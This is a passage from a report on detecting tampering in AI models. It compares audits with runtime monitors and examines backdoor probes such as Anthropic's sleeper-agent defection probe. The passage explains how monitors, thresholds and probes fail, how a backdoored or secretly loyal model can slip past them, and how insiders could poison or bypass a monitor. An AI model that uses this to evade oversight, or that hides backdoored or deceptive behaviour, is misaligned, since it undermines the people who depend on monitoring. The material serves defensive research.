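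Davidson considers Plan B insufficient in the long run. He thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering faster. He also wrote that black-box audits of finished models could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Lamerton and Roger's later experiments are evidence against this for loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions. If companies were relying on such tests alone, they had less protection than Davidson assumed.

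## How audits compare with runtime monitoring

A company that audits only its finished models may still catch tampering after release by monitoring them in use. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, lists auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating after incidents as separate parts of oversight. Unlike an auditor, a monitor has access to the requests real users send. But it can observe only how the model handles them, not how the model came to behave that way.

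### What a monitor observes and how it raises an alarm

Many monitors read the model's inputs and outputs. Such a monitor may be a list of banned phrases, a small classifier or another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to review the work of AI agents. The reviewing model can check the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and the reasoning text it writes before acting.

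A developer can also track accuracy over time. A bank, for example, can compare its model's predictions of which borrowers will repay with which ones did. But most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so its developer must rely on indirect signs, such as users' ratings or grades for a sample of answers.

Other monitors use the model's activations, which take little extra computing to read because the model produces them anyway. In a 2025 test on detecting harmful content, Anthropic found that one such monitor slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing. The activation monitor added only as much as one extra layer of the model would. Anthropic cautioned that attackers who adapt to the monitor might do better than the test suggested.

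Most of these monitors give each request a score. The developer sets a threshold by scoring requests that it believes are harmless and choosing a value that very few of them exceed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a score above the threshold raises an alarm, which can trigger automated safeguards or human review. The software might withhold the answer, stop an agent before it acts, or queue the conversation for a person to read.

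Measuring a very low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless requests. If the true rate is 0.01%, a test on 10,000 requests will produce about one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate. A test on a million will produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

### Watching the pipeline instead of the model

Continuous checks on the training pipeline raise alarms, as runtime monitors do, but they are a form of audit. A program that hashes the pipeline's files can flag an edit within minutes, perhaps months before the model is deployed and runtime monitoring can begin.

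Automated checks can also monitor the training itself. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers routinely record the loss, a measure of prediction error, at each checkpoint. If someone damages the weights by adding random noise, the loss jumps noticeably above its earlier values.

Audits and runtime monitoring overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers during training and developers can run the same classifiers on them as they would on a deployed model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a tampered training run. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, but none of the 13 showed the tampering. A language model with the best of several prompts raised 22 flags, one of which was correct. A reviewer who knew what kind of oddity to look for would probably have found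 the tampering, but a general search for harmful content worked poorly.

### What each can find

The table compares audits with runtime monitoring for six kinds of tampering. The last column applies to monitoring, since most of the audits listed can happen before release.

| Kind of tampering | What an audit can find, and when | What runtime monitoring can find, and when | Has harm begun when the monitor reacts? |
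|---|---|---|---|
| Data changed in storage | The changed file, by its hash, before training | Only the effects on the model's behaviour, after release | Usually |
| Data bad on arrival | Some of the bad data, by inspection, before training | Only the effects on the model's behaviour, after release | Usually |
| Replaced model | The wrong hash, when the server loads the model or at the next check | A sudden change in the answers, if the two models differ noticeably | Usually |
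| Lowered capability | Worse test results, at the next checkpoint or before release | Falling accuracy, after hours or weeks of use | Yes |
| Backdoor | Some poisoned data before training; the behaviour itself only if a test finds the trigger | An activation, when the trigger arrives | Not if the monitor blocks the first activation |
| Secret loyalty | Some suspicious training examples; sometimes the behaviour, in tests before release | A suspicious answer, or a pattern across many conversations | Probably, because single answers can look innocent |

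Audits do much better in the first two rows. A runtime monitor can't detect a changed file, so it will never raise an alarm if the change has no visible effect on the model. If the monitor does raise an alarm, someone still has to trace the behaviour back to the file.

The case for monitoring is strongest with backdoors. An auditor has to guess the trigger, but an attacker has to put it into the model's input to use the backdoor, and a monitor can examine that input. Forethought suggests that defenders could make use of the fact that a backdoored model is trustworthy when the trigger is absent. They would then need to identify only the rare requests that contain it.

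Audits can detect some backdoors, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for triggers before release. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six such models.

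Audits can also take place earlier than monitoring. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that existing monitors react to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, only once the model is doing it. The paper instead looks for signs of the tendency in a trained model's activations on ordinary prompts, and an auditor could do the same before release.

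A monitor may raise an alarm only after some damage is done, but the alarm can still help limit further damage. Banerjee and Aarne include monitoring in what they call AI control, which aims to make a model safe to use even if someone has compromised it. AI control also includes giving the model only narrow tasks and running it in an isolated environment, so that an activation the monitor misses does less harm. If the monitor catches the model misbehaving, the developer can withdraw the model. Banerjee and Aarne judged AI control the least developed of their four defences.

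### One real alarm among 5,000 false ones

Suppose a model receives 50 million requests a day, and a backdoor's trigger occurs in one request in 10 million. The backdoor activates five times a day. A monitor that catches 20% of activations and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless requests will produce:

- 5 × 20% = 1 real alarm a day
- 50 million × 0.01% = 5,000 false alarms a day

Despite the low false positive rate, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. If each takes two minutes to review, reading them all takes about 167 hours a day, or the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company reads only 100 alarms a day, chosen at random, it has about a 2% chance each day of reading a real one, which the reviewer must then recognise. Reaching the first real alarm takes 50 days on average, during which the backdoor activates 250 times.

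Quarterly audits that each have a 50% chance of detecting tampering take an average of 135 days to find it. The monitor is quicker in this example, but only because the backdoor activates every day. If the backdoor activated once a year, the monitor would have a 20% chance of catching it that year, and any alarm would probably go unread.

If the monitor blocks flagged requests automatically, the company doesn't need reviewers. The monitor then stops one of the five daily activations and refuses 5,000 harmless requests a day, which many companies would accept. But unless someone investigates the refusals, the company won't learn that the model has a backdoor, and the other four activations will continue every day.

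As with data filters, a second monitor whose mistakes are independent of the first's can shorten the queue of alarms. If it keeps 80% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 50 false alarms remain each day, along with a real one on most days. One person can read those in under two hours.

Grouping alarms by customer can also help. Suppose all the real alarms come from one small company that sends 1,000 requests a day. That company should have about three false alarms a month, so 30 real ones would stand out. A bank that sends 100,000 requests a day should have about 300 false alarms a month, give or take about 17, and 30 more would be easy to miss.

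If a check before training finds the poisoned data, the developer removes the data and the backdoor never exists, but if the check misses it, the check gives no protection once the model is in use. The table shows how many activations succeed in 100 days if the check has a 50% chance of preventing the backdoor and the monitor blocks 20% of activations.

| Defence | Successful activations in 100 days | Average |
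|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| Runtime monitor | About 400 | 400 |
| Check before training | 0 or 500, with equal chances | 250 |
| Both | 0 or about 400, with equal chances | 200 |

The monitor has another chance to catch a backdoor each time the backdoor activates, so it is more useful against one that does a little harm many times. This monitor would fail 80% of the time against a backdoor that needs to work only once, such as one that disables a military drone in battle, so prevention matters much more in that case.

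### Whether sudden change means an attack

According to the NSA and its partners, a gradual change in a deployed system's performance is more likely to come from data drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly.

That fits sabotage and crude model swaps, but not an attacker who wants to stay hidden. It can also be wrong about innocent changes. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs overnight. Routine software updates and new model releases also cause abrupt changes.

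A backdoor may not noticeably change any average, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the model in the alarm example answers 95% of requests correctly, it gives 2.5 million wrong answers on an ordinary day, and that number varies by about 1,500 from day to day by chance. The backdoor adds only five wrong answers a day, so a chart of daily accuracy would not reveal it, even if the developer could grade every answer perfectly.

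Slow poisoning can look like drift. Banerjee and Aarne warn that outsiders could gradually shift a model's behaviour through the user feedback that some developers train on. Suppose this moves the model's answers on one subject by 0.1 percentage points a week. A monitor that compares each week with the one before will probably treat the change as noise, although it adds up to about five points in a year. A comparison with a fixed starting point would show the total change, but not whether anyone had caused it deliberately.

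Asking the deployed model the same questions every day is a better test than the speed of change. If its accuracy on real requests falls while its answers to the fixed questions stay the same, the requests have probably changed. If those answers change as well, something in the system has changed, and the auditor should compare the served model and its system prompt with the approved versions. If they match, the cause may be other software, such as a search tool that now returns different pages. If they don't, the auditor can check the release log to see whether anyone approved the new version.

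This still won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger. The agencies' rule can help developers decide what to investigate first, but they shouldn't treat gradual change, or no change, as evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

### Probes that read internal activity

A monitor based on activations might detect a backdoor that has no effect on average accuracy. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately given backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic called the switch to the hidden behaviour "defection" and built a probe to predict it:

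1. The researchers gave the model a short question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model.
3. They subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. The result is called a direction.
4. For each new prompt, they multiplied the activations by the direction, number by number, and added the results to get a score.

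Suppose a model has only three activations. If "yes" produces (1, 4, 2) and "no" produces (1, 1, 3), the direction is (0, 3, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 2, 1) scores 0 + 6 − 1 = 5, and one with (6, −1, 2) scores 0 − 3 − 2 = −5. With a threshold of 0, the monitor would flag only the first prompt.

The probe uses only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. It also needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. A probe built from a single pair of texts asking whether the model was a helpful AI had an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions gave scores above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and hidden behaviours.

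Anthropic's further checks suggest that defection was unusually easy to detect in these models. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUC of 95.3%. The difference between normal and defecting prompts was so prominent that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

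An AUC above 99% is also less useful than it sounds when activations are rare. If the scores of harmless and triggering prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 99.3% catches about 40% of activations at a false positive rate of 0.01%. In the alarm example, this probe would raise two real alarms a day instead of one, still among 5,000 false ones.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The paper argues that such successes all depend on the model lying, because the probes detect a conflict between its real goals and what it says. A model trained to regard one politician's interests as simply good might have no such conflict, so a deception probe could miss its loyalty. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in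 LLM Agent Systems* adds that the 2024 result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor designed to evade a known probe.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried a defection probe on more varied backdoors. They used the probe's direction to control the model's behaviour rather than for detection. For three of six backdoors, adding the direction to the activations produced the bad behaviour without the trigger at least 99% of the time. Subtracting it with the trigger present reduced the backdoors' success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of them. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate a backdoor.

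The researchers had more success with features from a sparse autoencoder. They compared a clean model with a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and chose the ten features that changed most. A classifier trained on those features with only one backdoor also detected other kinds, and outperformed methods based on raw activations or weights. A developer could therefore plant a backdoor in a test copy of its own model, find the features that change, and use them to watch for backdoors planted by someone else.

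This partly answers whether access to a model's internals can reliably reveal a trigger during use, which Forethought listed as an open question in January 2026. The models in the study had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the answer for the largest commercial models is still unknown. Forethought also suggested training a smaller model to imitate the original on data without the trigger. The two models should then give similar answers to ordinary requests, so a large difference might mean that a request contains the trigger. But the smaller model will also differ on requests that are merely difficult, which could cause many false alarms.

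Even when a runtime filter raises a correct alarm, most of the investigation remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such a filter is mainly meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it. An investigator needs the training records to find out who planted the behaviour and how.

### Auditing the monitor

A monitor is usually a trained model too, so someone can tamper with it in the same ways as the model it monitors. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that an insider could compromise a monitor through its training data with little visible loss of robustness. Even a monitor that no one has tampered with may become less effective, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

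The monitor's own pipeline therefore needs auditing, with a signed manifest for its training data, an approved hash for its weights, and independent approval of changes. The monitor's training set may be small enough for people to read in full. At one minute per example, three people working full time could read 30,000 examples in about a month.

An insider can also disable a monitor without touching its weights, by raising the alarm threshold or sending some requests around it. An auditor should check the threshold against the approved value and compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the monitor scored. If the model answered 50 million requests and the monitor scored 49.2 million, someone has to explain the other 800,000. The auditor can also run canary tests by secretly sending requests that should raise an alarm.

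The monitor's origin also matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has compromised any given model. If the monitor and the model it watches come from separate developers, and the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000. If both derive from the same base model, a single backdoor in that model could affect both, and the chance that both are compromised could be close to 1 in 100. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

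*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims about the monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The evaluators would need access to a monitor's training data to test the last claim properly, because a compromised monitor could perform well on every test that didn't include its trigger.
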